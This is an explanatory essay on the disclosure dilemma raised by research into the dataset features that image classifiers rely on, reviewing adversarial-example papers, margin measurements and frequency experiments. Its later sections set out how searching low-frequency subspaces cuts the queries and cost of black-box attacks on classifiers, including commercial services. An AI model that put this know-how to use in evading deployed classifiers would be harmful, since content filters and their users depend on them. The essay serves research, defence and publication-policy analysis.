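# Publishing analyses of dataset features that can make adversarial attacks more efficient: the dual-use risk and disclosure practice

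## Adversarial examples, benchmark datasets and the disclosure question

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Developers train it on a large collection of labelled pictures, and it learns to rely on whatever properties help tell the classes apart. Researchers call these properties discriminative features. People can see some of them, such as the loop of a 6, but not others, such as a very faint, fine-grained texture. A study that identifies these features helps explain why a classifier assigns the classes it does. It can also help an attacker cause misclassifications, because it indicates which small changes to a picture are most likely to work.

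In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how much they needed to change an image in different directions before a trained network changed its answer, and linked the differences to features of the training data. At the end of the paper, they wrote that the main possible negative implication of their work was that someone could maliciously use those features to make adversarial attacks more efficient.

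It is unclear what anyone should do about this warning. The paper contains no new attack. Its measurements were made with DeepFool, an algorithm that two of the researchers helped publish in 2016 and that looks for the smallest change that flips a network's answer. The researchers did not require the altered images to be valid pictures, since they needed only the distances. They named no vulnerable product. They trained some of the networks themselves and took others ready-trained from PyTorch, a free software library, and anyone can download the three image collections they studied. The attacker's advantage was also not entirely new, since the researchers say their analysis explains why several published attacks had become more efficient by keeping to coarse, low-frequency patterns.

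Unlike a flaw in a web browser, this finding could not be reported to a vendor who would be expected to fix it. It is also unclear what withholding it would have kept from an attacker. Still, the paper states that identifying the small set of directions on which a network depends could speed up attacks, because the attacker would have less to search.

### Adversarial examples and decision boundaries

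A neural network classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for image $x$ and each class $k$, then predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between classes $k$ and $\ell$ is the set of images for which $f_k(x) - f_\ell(x) = 0$, where even a tiny change to the image can change which of the two classes scores higher. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the boundary is a surface in that space.

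An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. The change itself is the perturbation. In geometrical terms the perturbation carries the image across the decision boundary, and the attacker wants a short route. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues define the shortest one within a chosen set of directions $S$ as

$$\delta_S(x) = \arg\min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x),$$

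where $F(x)$ is the class that the network chooses and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. That length is the margin of $x$ in $S$. Where the margin is small, a faint change is enough. Where it is large, an attacker who searches in those directions wastes effort.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though similar attacks on spam filters go back at least to 2004. The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a class they had chosen. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified one set of photographs correctly but labelled the altered version of each as an ostrich. A viewer can hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals.

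Random noise has a much weaker effect. When the same researchers covered MNIST digits in so much noise that people could barely read them, the classifier still got about half of them right. It got every adversarial version wrong, even though the changes were roughly a sixteenth as large. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, so a map of the sensitive directions could help an attacker.

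Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training pictures into two halves and trained networks on each. A relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained on the other half. So the weakness seems to come partly from the data and the task, and only partly from the individual model. In a comparison of six models, however, examples made for one model caused error rates of between 2 and 87 per cent in another, depending on the pair.

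### What an attacker can see, and what a query costs

How an attacker finds a perturbation depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, as described by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Such an attacker can calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and use it to choose the perturbation. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can only send inputs, called queries, and read the outputs, as any customer of an online image-recognition service can. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

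Without the gradient, the attacker has to repeatedly change the image a little, submit it, and check whether the score for the correct class drops. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, and testing them one by one is slow. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimated that earlier methods needed on the order of millions of queries to push an ImageNet classifier to a chosen wrong class. They also priced such an attack on Clarifai, which sold a service for flagging indecent images and charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, a million queries would cost about $2,400.

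Their own method estimated the gradient from random changes to the whole image. Against an ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on 99.2 per cent of images with a median of 11,550 queries, or about $28 at Clarifai's rate. The saving depended on how much information the classifier returned. When the attacker could see only the top label, without any score, the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

Researchers therefore usually measure the efficiency of a black-box attack by the number of queries it needs, a convention set out in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018). NIST calls reducing that number the primary challenge for attacks of this type and reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. The count is still a rough measure. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that in systems that screen for malware or banned content, a query that sets off the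 alarm can hurt the attacker much more than one that passes, because it may lead to a block or human inspection. Even a few hundred such queries are enough to alert a defender. Some attackers need hardly any queries because they train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods and try the results on the real target. This is easier if they can get similar training data.

### Why many models share one dataset

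*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) defines a benchmark as a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a performance measure, and a public ranking of models. MNIST, the simplest of the three datasets discussed here, contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Researchers consider it solved because current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. ImageNet contains larger photographs, and its most common version has 1,000 classes. Researchers treat success on ImageNet as a proxy for progress in image classification generally.

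Researchers share benchmarks because a fair comparison of two methods requires testing both on the same data. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, models rank in much the same order on many other datasets as they do on ImageNet, although their accuracy figures differ. Researchers also concentrate on a small share of the available datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) drew on Papers With Code, a public index of results, and found that as many papers used the top 5 per cent of computer vision datasets as used all the others.

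This concentration matters for security because a finding about ImageNet's features is relevant to many networks at once, including some used outside the laboratory. The magazine Logic lists mapping refugee settlements and identifying military targets among the purposes of systems built on ImageNet. It is harder to judge how far such a finding applies to a product trained on private data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found different patterns in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so an attacker cannot assume that a finding about a public benchmark also applies to the target.

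### Explanation, method and code

A paper can release an explanation of why a system fails, a method for making it fail, or working code that carries out the method. People who argue about publication are often thinking of different kinds of release. The step from explanation to method can be very short, as in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014).

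Their explanation was that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, always in whichever direction raises the sum. If the average size of a weight is $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. The individual shifts stay tiny, but their joint effect grows with the number of inputs, and images have a great many. From this the authors derived an attack that fits on one line, the fast gradient sign method:

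$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $J$ is the error that training tries to reduce, $\theta$ is the set of network parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker needs only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple MNIST classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered digits.

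The same formula was also useful for defence. Because it produced adversarial examples with so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could mix them into the training data, a procedure now called adversarial training. This reduced one type of network's error rate on such examples from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent.

Ilyas and colleagues released the full source code of their attacks, so a reader could run them without working out the details. *Hold me tight!* provides an explanation and code that reproduces its experiments, but an attacker would still have to turn the finding into a search procedure, although other researchers had already done this for low-frequency patterns.

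Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that code is especially useful to less capable attackers, since capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. They argue that a strong scientific insight most helps skilled people who would not quite have reached it on their own. On this view, an explanation published without an attack tool is harder for a novice to apply but may help an expert considerably. They add that such a publication will often prompt further work that makes the explanation easier to apply.

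### Dual use and disclosure

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as the fast gradient sign method does. Publishing a result that attackers could use does harm only if it adds to what they could already do. This added harm is the publication's marginal risk. NIST recounts a case in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Attackers who can rely on such simple edits have little need for a study of image frequencies.

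Computer security has long-standing customs for publishing a weakness. Under coordinated disclosure, often called responsible disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the weakness and publishes after an agreed time. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all details immediately, without waiting for a fix. The idea of waiting for a fix is hard to apply to adversarial examples. In March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, issued a note on them. CERT/CC classed the weakness as one in the learning algorithm itself, notified no vendor because the note concerned no specific product, and knew of no specific practical solution.

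Whether the EPFL and ETH researchers were right to worry, and whether they could have done more than write a warning, depends on several questions. How do researchers find out which features a classifier relies on, and how many queries does that knowledge save an attacker? Does the same risk arise with text or malware, which an attacker cannot alter as freely as an image? What do authors write when they have to state the negative implications of their work? Whom can they tell about a weakness that isn't specific to one product, and what precautions do they take before publishing? Given the answers, should they publish such analyses openly, withhold part of them, or release them with a defence?

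## How researchers find the features a classifier relies on

The developers of a classifier rarely know which features it uses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues inferred these features by choosing a set of directions, or subspace, $S$ and measuring the margin $\|\delta_S(x)\|_2$, the distance from an input $x$ to the decision boundary within $S$. They took a small margin as a sign that the network uses a discriminative feature in those directions. If the margin was very large, they regarded the network as invariant, or nearly unaffected by changes in those directions.

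The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which answers according to the sign of a weighted sum of the pixel values. If $w$ is the list of weights, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues give the margin as

$$\|\delta_S(x)\|_2 = \frac{|w^\top x|}{\|P_S(w)\|_2},$$

where $P_S(w)$ is the part of $w$ that lies in $S$. The more weight the classifier puts on the directions in $S$, the shorter the perturbation. If it puts no weight there, the denominator is zero and no perturbation in $S$ changes the answer, however long it is.

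A deep network has a curved boundary, so this formula does not apply directly. DeepFool treats the boundary near the image as flat and moves the image by the shortest step that would reach it. It repeats this from each new position until the classification changes. The researchers used a version that stays within $S$. It finds a perturbation that changes the classification, though a slightly shorter one may exist. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, used the same flat approximation for a related attack and justified it by the low average curvature of decision boundaries close to real images.

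### A test with a known feature

Real datasets do not come with a list of their features, so the researchers first tried the method on artificial data. They generated 10,000 points with 100 coordinates each. One coordinate determined the class and the other 99 contained random noise. They then rotated the whole dataset at random, in case the network favoured single coordinates, and trained a network with ten hidden layers of 500 units. It classified every test point correctly. They measured the margins of 1,000 points:

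| Directions searched | 5th percentile | Median margin | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 noise directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |
| A 3-dimensional subspace of noise only | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |

The method found the feature, since a typical point had to move about 40 times as far to cross the boundary in the small noise subspace as along the informative direction. The distance in the random subspace fell in between because random directions almost always lean slightly towards the informative one, so a long enough move along them crosses the boundary. The method also has a limitation: if researchers measure along directions unrelated to the features, all the margins look alike.

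The margins in the noise directions are large but finite, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved that this also holds for a linear classifier after one step of training. Its weight on the feature grows in proportion to the number of training points $N$, while its weights on the noise, which come from chance correlations with the labels, grow only with $\sqrt{N}$. The noise weights therefore shrink relative to the feature weight as the dataset grows, but a finite dataset never removes them entirely.

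The paper's formula is inconsistent with the distance it reports to the boundary. The formula places the two classes at +5 and −5 along the feature, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each point. The measured distance of 2.50, which the paper describes as half the feature size, fits classes that are 5 apart. The comparison between directions is valid with either spacing.

### Frequency bands in real images

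For real images, the researchers needed directions they could choose without knowing the features. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Each pattern is one direction in which an image can change. They moved a window from the coarsest patterns to the finest and measured the margins of 500 to 1,000 test images at each position.

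On MNIST and ImageNet the margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, so a faint, coarse change could flip the answer, but a fine-grained change had to be much stronger. On CIFAR-10 the margins were fairly even across all frequencies, which suggests that the network also used fine patterns that people do not see. The researchers suspected that the low resolution of CIFAR-10 caused this, since shrinking a photograph without smoothing it first can move coarse information into the fine patterns, but they did not test this explanation.

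The trend on each dataset was similar across several network designs and for both training and test images. It disappeared when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the DCT patterns with random directions, as expected from the artificial data. The DCT is therefore partly aligned with the features of these datasets, though the researchers say a better-matched set of directions would probably give a sharper contrast between small and large margins.

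It is hard to connect a frequency band to the objects in a picture. Modas, who also worked on the 2020 paper, describes an attack called SparseFool that changes as few pixels as possible, which lets researchers see where the changes fall. In the CIFAR-10 examples examined, the changes often seemed to fall around the heads of animals, and they sometimes seemed to resemble antlers when the network changed its answer to "deer". The perturbations were also quite specific to each network. On ImageNet, those made for one network fooled another in only 8 to 28 per cent of cases.

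### Changing the data to find the cause

The frequency pattern alone does not prove that the data are responsible, because the design of image networks or the training algorithm might make the networks more sensitive to coarse patterns whatever pictures they learn from. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore changed the data and kept the rest of the set-up the same.

In the first of these tests, they swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the result. The swap loses no information, but it moves the informative patterns to the other end of the frequency range. If the network's design alone determined the margins, the swap would not have changed them. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved with the data to high frequencies, so the network's design and the training algorithm can't be the only explanation. The design may still have some influence,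 because the new margins were not an exact mirror image of the old ones. The test showed little on CIFAR-10, where the margins barely varied with frequency before the swap.

The networks could still learn from the swapped images. LeNet, a small network, reached 99.34 per cent accuracy on swapped MNIST, against 99.35 per cent on the original. The much larger ResNet-50 fell from 76.15 to 68.12 per cent on ImageNet, though the researchers stopped that training early to save computing time.

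The claim for CIFAR-10 was that the network also used features at high frequencies, so it needed a different test. The researchers removed the finer, high-frequency patterns from the training images, keeping only a 16 by 16 block of the coarsest ones. A network trained on these filtered images had much larger margins at high frequencies, as did a network trained on the normal images and then briefly on the filtered ones. The small margins at high frequencies had therefore depended on information in the training images, not only on the network itself.

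The accuracy figures support this. DenseNet-121, the network in the main experiment, classified 93.03 per cent of the normal test images correctly after normal training and 89.67 per cent after training on filtered images. When the researchers tested the normally trained network on filtered images, its accuracy fell to 27.45 per cent. A network trained without fine patterns has no boundaries in those directions, so adding the patterns back does little harm. Removing them can cause errors in a network that has learned to use them.

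The 27.45 per cent figure comes from one network design. On the same filtered images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report 46.99 per cent for ResNet-18 and 61.4 per cent for VGG-19, two other common designs. All three networks did worse without the fine patterns, but some relied on them much more than others.

A large margin is evidence about what a network uses, and a dataset may contain other features that a different network would pick up. For example, networks trained on normal MNIST have large margins at high frequencies. When the researchers removed the coarse patterns and trained ResNet-18 on what was left, it classified 98.71 per cent of similarly filtered test digits correctly. The high frequencies therefore contained useful information that the normally trained networks had not used.

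Boundaries can also disappear if the training data change. The researchers trained a network on two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 together, one with only coarse patterns and one with only fine patterns. The network scored 57.29 per cent on the fine version. After further training on the coarse version alone, its score fell to 10.01 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. When the researchers brought the fine version back into training, the score recovered to 59.11 per cent.

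### How training changes the features in use

A very small change to the training data can change which feature a network uses. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made another artificial dataset in which either of two features could perfectly separate the classes. One was simple, with each class on its own side, but the distance between the classes was small. The other had larger distances, but the classes alternated along it in stripes. When the size of the simple feature was below 0.2, the network made almost no use of it and learned the stripes. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to using only the simple feature. The researchers suggest that training tends to produce classifiers that place each class in one connected region, and that the simple feature makes this easy only once it is large enough.

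Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used this sensitivity to explain adversarial training, which shifts each training image only slightly but greatly changes the resulting network. The margins grew on all three datasets, especially at high frequencies. This was surprising because the perturbations used during training on CIFAR-10 lay almost entirely at low frequencies. They concluded that small shifts in some directions can hide features in others. They also reported that adversarial training lowered DenseNet-121's accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images from 93.03 to 82.90 per cent, and that the network classified 54.86 per cent correctly under attack.

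Changing a few training images can be enough to move a classifier's decision boundary locally. The researchers took a trained CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 training images with correctly labelled adversarial versions, and trained it a little further. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved much further away in the direction of the original attack. It changed far less around 1,000 images they had left unchanged. An attacker's map of small margins may therefore be a poor guide to an adversarially trained network, even one trained on the same dataset.

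### The reviewers' objections

Four reviewers assessed the paper by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The most serious objection came from one reviewer who found the claim that discriminative features cause small margins "only tenuously substantiated", because the artificial data were very simple and the patterns in real images might have an unknown cause. The researchers replied that nobody knows the true features of a real dataset, so the only possible experiment is to change the data and see whether the margins change too. They pointed to the frequency swap and the filtering as experiments of this kind. The reviewer accepted most of this and raised the paper's rating, but still had some concerns about confounding factors.

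The reply is convincing for the broad claim, because the frequency swap is a proper intervention and the margins on MNIST and ImageNet moved as predicted. But the swap changes whole frequency bands, so it cannot link a small margin to any particular feature within a band. The researchers also claimed only that the margin would be largest in the directions the network does not use, and said they did not expect it to be proportional to how informative a feature is.

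The same reviewer asked whether the pattern might be an artefact of DeepFool. If the algorithm overestimated distances more at high frequencies than at low ones, the measurements could show a slope that did not exist. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replied that attacks that need more computation generally find very similar perturbations. They also repeated the MNIST measurement with a stronger search, which found slightly smaller margins but the same relative differences between the bands. This answers the concern for MNIST and LeNet, but one dataset and one network are limited evidence.

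Another reviewer thought the paper's main limitation was that its experiments on real images used only DCT directions. The researchers replied that the DCT has a long history in image processing, that earlier work on robustness had used it, and that random directions show no differences. These are good reasons for choosing the DCT, but they do not establish that networks organise what they learn by frequency. Another set of directions might let an attacker or a defender identify more precisely the features a classifier relies on.

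### Robust and non-robust features

The 2020 paper built on a different and better-known account of features by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. (Two of its authors, Ilyas and Engstrom, also worked on the query-limited attacks described earlier.) They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the pictured object looks. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

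$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done their worst:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and the infimum corresponds to the most damaging one. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with $\gamma = 0$. It helps the classifier on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong answer.

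A discriminative feature in the sense of the 2020 paper may be robust or non-robust. In the artificial dataset with one informative direction, a typical point was 2.5 away from the boundary. That feature is robust if the attacker may move points by at most 1, but non-robust if the limit is 3. Ilyas and colleagues divide features according to a chosen limit on the perturbation, whereas the margin measures how large a perturbation has to be to reach the boundary. Their main experiment shows that non-robust features exist but does not locate them. The measurements by frequency were an attempt to find where they lie.

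In that experiment, the researchers chose a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training image. They added a small adversarial perturbation to each image so that a normal classifier would assign it to the new class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. A picture of a dog, for example, may have the label "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier on this dataset and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images.

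The classifier labelled 63.3 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. The visible contents of the training pictures had almost no connection with their labels, so the classifier must have learned mainly from patterns in the perturbations that also apply to unaltered images. Perturbations that were just meaningless noise that happened to fool one network would not have produced this result.

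The perturbations may have added a little visible information about the new class, which would weaken the result. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh which found that such leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy. They also ran a stricter version in which every image of a given class received the same wrong label. The visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, which should have lowered accuracy on normal images, but the classifier still reached 43.7 per cent. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the original and stricter versions gave 87.9 and 64.4 per cent.

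These results may also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that changes those features will affect all of them. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

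### Confirmations and corrections

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets, including tissue samples and X-rays. Classifiers trained only on non-robust features reached 59.24 per cent accuracy on the tissue images, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, and 81.62 per cent on chest images for detecting pneumonia, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The finding thus extends beyond photographs of animals and vehicles, although the researchers used only one network design and images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

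Mouton and colleagues also showed why developers may hesitate to remove such features. Adversarial training, which discourages their use, lowered accuracy on the tissue images from 88.55 to 76.08 per cent. But on images degraded by blur, noise or compression, the adversarially trained network was more accurate, with 45.78 against 24.89 per cent. *Natural Jammers* (October 2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead normal networks even on unaltered photographs. It also recounts a 2023 critique, according to which these features are useful only for networks that learn from labelled examples and do not carry over to other kinds of training.

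Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct correction in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They first reproduced the relabelling results on CIFAR-10, with 62.0 per cent for random labels and 33.4 per cent for the stricter version. To find out how many adversarial examples use features of the data at all, they then trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. If a perturbation also changed the answers of these networks, it probably altered a feature that all the networks had learned from the data. The researchers called a perturbation an adversarial bug if it affected only the network under attack.

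When the attack could change each pixel by at most 3/255 of its range, about 40 per cent of the successful examples had little effect on the other networks, but at 8/255 the share fell to 0.2 per cent. Crawford and colleagues also built a relabelled dataset from perturbations designed not to transfer to other networks. A classifier trained on it was 11.3 per cent accurate on normal images, close to guessing, so these perturbations contained almost nothing that it could learn about the classes.

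This limits what an attacker could gain from a study of a dataset. Such a study can reveal features that many networks share, but not the quirks of a single network, which the faintest attacks often rely on. Some of the small margins measured in 2020 may also reflect bugs, because the margin is the length of the smallest successful perturbation and bugs are most common among small perturbations. Bugs are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it was similar across network designs and shifted with the data when the researchers swapped the frequencies. Crawford and colleagues used a different attack and did not restrict it to frequency bands, so their percentages do not apply directly to the 2020 measurements.

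In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust features, by adjusting images until an adversarially trained network represented them in the same way as the originals. A network trained normally on these images had some resistance to attacks, which suggested that vulnerability is a property of the dataset. Crawford and colleagues weakened this result by showing that the resistance disappeared under stronger attacks. With changes of up to 8/255, such a network classified 2.0 per cent of images correctly, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained one. They found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, even though it had learned from the cleaned images. The features a network uses therefore depend on how it processes the data as well as on what the data contain.

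Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute more of the vulnerability to the network. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. Their small test model represented 100 features with 20 units. An attacker can change many overlapping features at once. If feature $i$ changes by $\delta_i$ and overlaps with the target feature by $\epsilon_i$, the total effect on the target is $\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i$, which can be large even when every term is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument about linear models, but it applied to pixels instead of features inside the network.

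In the small model, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly. They therefore regard superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples, but don't claim to have shown that it is the main one. They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing that a new network can learn from the perturbations because these activate overlapping combinations of useful features.

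The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. On an artificial dataset where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a less hopeful explanation. It compares the images that a network confidently assigns to a class with the natural images that people would put in that class, and finds that the network's set extends in vastly more independent directions. If this is the underlying cause, protecting the few directions with the smallest margins would still leave an attacker many others.

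## How knowing the features makes an attack cheaper

A white-box attacker can calculate which way to change an image, but a black-box attacker has to find out by trial and error. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) report in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that a white-box attack on an ImageNet network may need as few as 10 gradient calculations. The black-box attacks of the time needed roughly 10,000 to 100,000 queries.

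Most of those queries achieve very little. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size can change in 150,528 independent directions, and a direction picked at random is almost always nearly at right angles to the shortest route across the decision boundary. Moving the image in that direction hardly brings it closer to being misclassified. An attacker who knows which directions the classifier responds to can skip the rest. How much this helps depends on how well the chosen directions match the ones the classifier uses.

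### The shortest step in a restricted search

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance $m$, and let $u$ be the direction that points straight at it, written as a vector of length 1. A perturbation $\delta$ carries the image a distance $u^\top \delta$ towards the boundary, so the attack succeeds once $u^\top \delta$ reaches $m$. If the attacker searches only a subspace $S$, the only part of $u$ that helps is its projection onto $S$, written $P_S(u)$:

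$$u^\top \delta = P_S(u)^\top \delta \leq \|P_S(u)\|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2 .$$

The two sides are equal when $\delta$ points along the projection, which is therefore the best direction available. The shortest successful step has length

$$\|\delta_S\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|P_S(u)\|_2}.$$

This is the margin formula for a linear classifier from the previous section, with the weights replaced by the distance to the boundary.

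Suppose the attacker knows nothing and picks a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $D$-dimensional space. Because $u$ has length 1, its projection onto the subspace has a squared length of about $k/D$. The projection's length is therefore about $\sqrt{k/D}$, and the shortest step is about $m\sqrt{D/k}$. If the subspace contains $u$, the projection has length 1 and the shortest step is $m$.

In the artificial dataset with one informative direction, a typical point was 2.5 away from the boundary in a space of 100 dimensions. The shortest step to the boundary should be about $2.5 \times \sqrt{100/3} = 14.4$ in a random 3-dimensional subspace, but it is 2.5 in one that includes the informative direction.

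Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured a median of 12.08 for a linear classifier in a random 3-dimensional subspace, which is close to the estimate. The deep network's median of 27.90 is almost twice the estimate, perhaps because its boundary is not flat. A gap of this size is unsurprising in so few dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved upper and lower bounds for the flat case. With the settings from their own illustration, the bounds in this example are about 6 and 65. For subspaces of 250 dimensions or more, the bounds limit the error to less than 15 per cent. They also extended the result to gently curved boundaries and found that it described several deep networks very accurately.

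Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues print the factor for a random subspace as $\sqrt{S/D}$, where $S$ is the number of dimensions searched, but it should be $\sqrt{D/S}$. The printed factor would put the boundary in the example at a distance of 0.43, closer than the 2.5 that applies when the attacker may use every direction. This is impossible, because removing directions cannot bring the boundary closer. The margin should be divided by the printed expression, which is the typical length of the projection. The error does not affect their measurements.

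For an ImageNet photograph, the formula implies that a change in a single random direction has to be about 388 times as long as the smallest successful perturbation to succeed. This helps explain why random noise is a weak attack. But Fawzi and colleagues point out that when an attacker is restricted to a random 1 per cent of the dimensions, the shortest successful step is only about 10 times the minimum, which people might still not notice in a complex image.

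An attack's efficiency depends on the number of queries as well as the length of the perturbation. The number of queries depends on how many directions the attacker has to explore. If the classifier returns scores and the boundary is flat, the attacker can learn how the score changes by making one query for the original image and one for each direction. In the example, this takes 101 queries for the whole space and 4 for a 3-dimensional subspace.

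Searching a random subspace saves queries but requires a perturbation almost six times as long, and the longer perturbation may be too visible to use. If the subspace contains $u$, the perturbation need not be any longer, so an attacker who knows the features can save queries without this drawback.

### Searching only the coarse patterns

Guo and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2019, guessed that such a subspace might lie in an image's low frequencies. Compression formats such as JPEG work because low frequencies hold most of a photograph's recognisable content, and the researchers expected classifiers to respond mainly to the same patterns. They therefore wrote the perturbation as a sum of DCT patterns and kept only the coarsest. Keeping an eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions, or 1 in 64.

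They first tested the idea without any search, by adding random noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Noise of a given strength fooled the network most often when confined to a space of about this size, and least often when it covered all frequencies.

They then ran a white-box attack to test whether small perturbations still existed in the reduced space. This table lists perturbation lengths relative to the unrestricted attack, calculated from the average squared errors that Guo and colleagues report. The last column gives the estimate $\sqrt{D/k}$ for a random subspace of the same size.

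| Dimensions searched | Successful attacks | Length of the perturbation | Expected length in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |

The low-frequency space was far better than a random one. If the boundary were flat, a length of 1.6 would mean that one sixty-fourth of the dimensions accounted for about 40 per cent of the squared length of $u$. The attack can also be restricted to too few dimensions. With 147, it succeeded on only 56 per cent of images.

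The researchers then restricted two existing black-box attacks in the same way. The boundary attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, using only the predicted label. With the restriction, the median number of queries it needed fell from 4,020 to 1,128. The median for the gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues fell from 22,389 to 12,444. These figures are not directly comparable with the median of 11,550 given earlier, because Guo and colleagues set their own limit on the perturbation. At Clarifai's rate, the savings are about $7 per image for the boundary attack and $24 for the gradient-estimating attack.

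A search space 64 times smaller thus did not make the attacks anywhere near 64 times more efficient. One reason is that the factor of 64 comes from the tests with noise and white-box access, while the size of the space varied in the query attacks. The gradient-estimating attack used a space only 4 times smaller than the original. The boundary attack tried spaces between 16 and 1,024 times smaller on each image and gradually dropped the least successful, so it used some queries to choose the space. It also has to approach the original image in many small steps, however well it chooses its directions.

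Part of the 3.6-fold reduction in queries for the boundary attack is unrelated to frequency. The original version used two queries per step. Guo and colleagues fixed one of its settings in the low-frequency version, which reduced this to one. The median number of steps fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8. The reduction for the gradient-estimating attack was also 1.8-fold.

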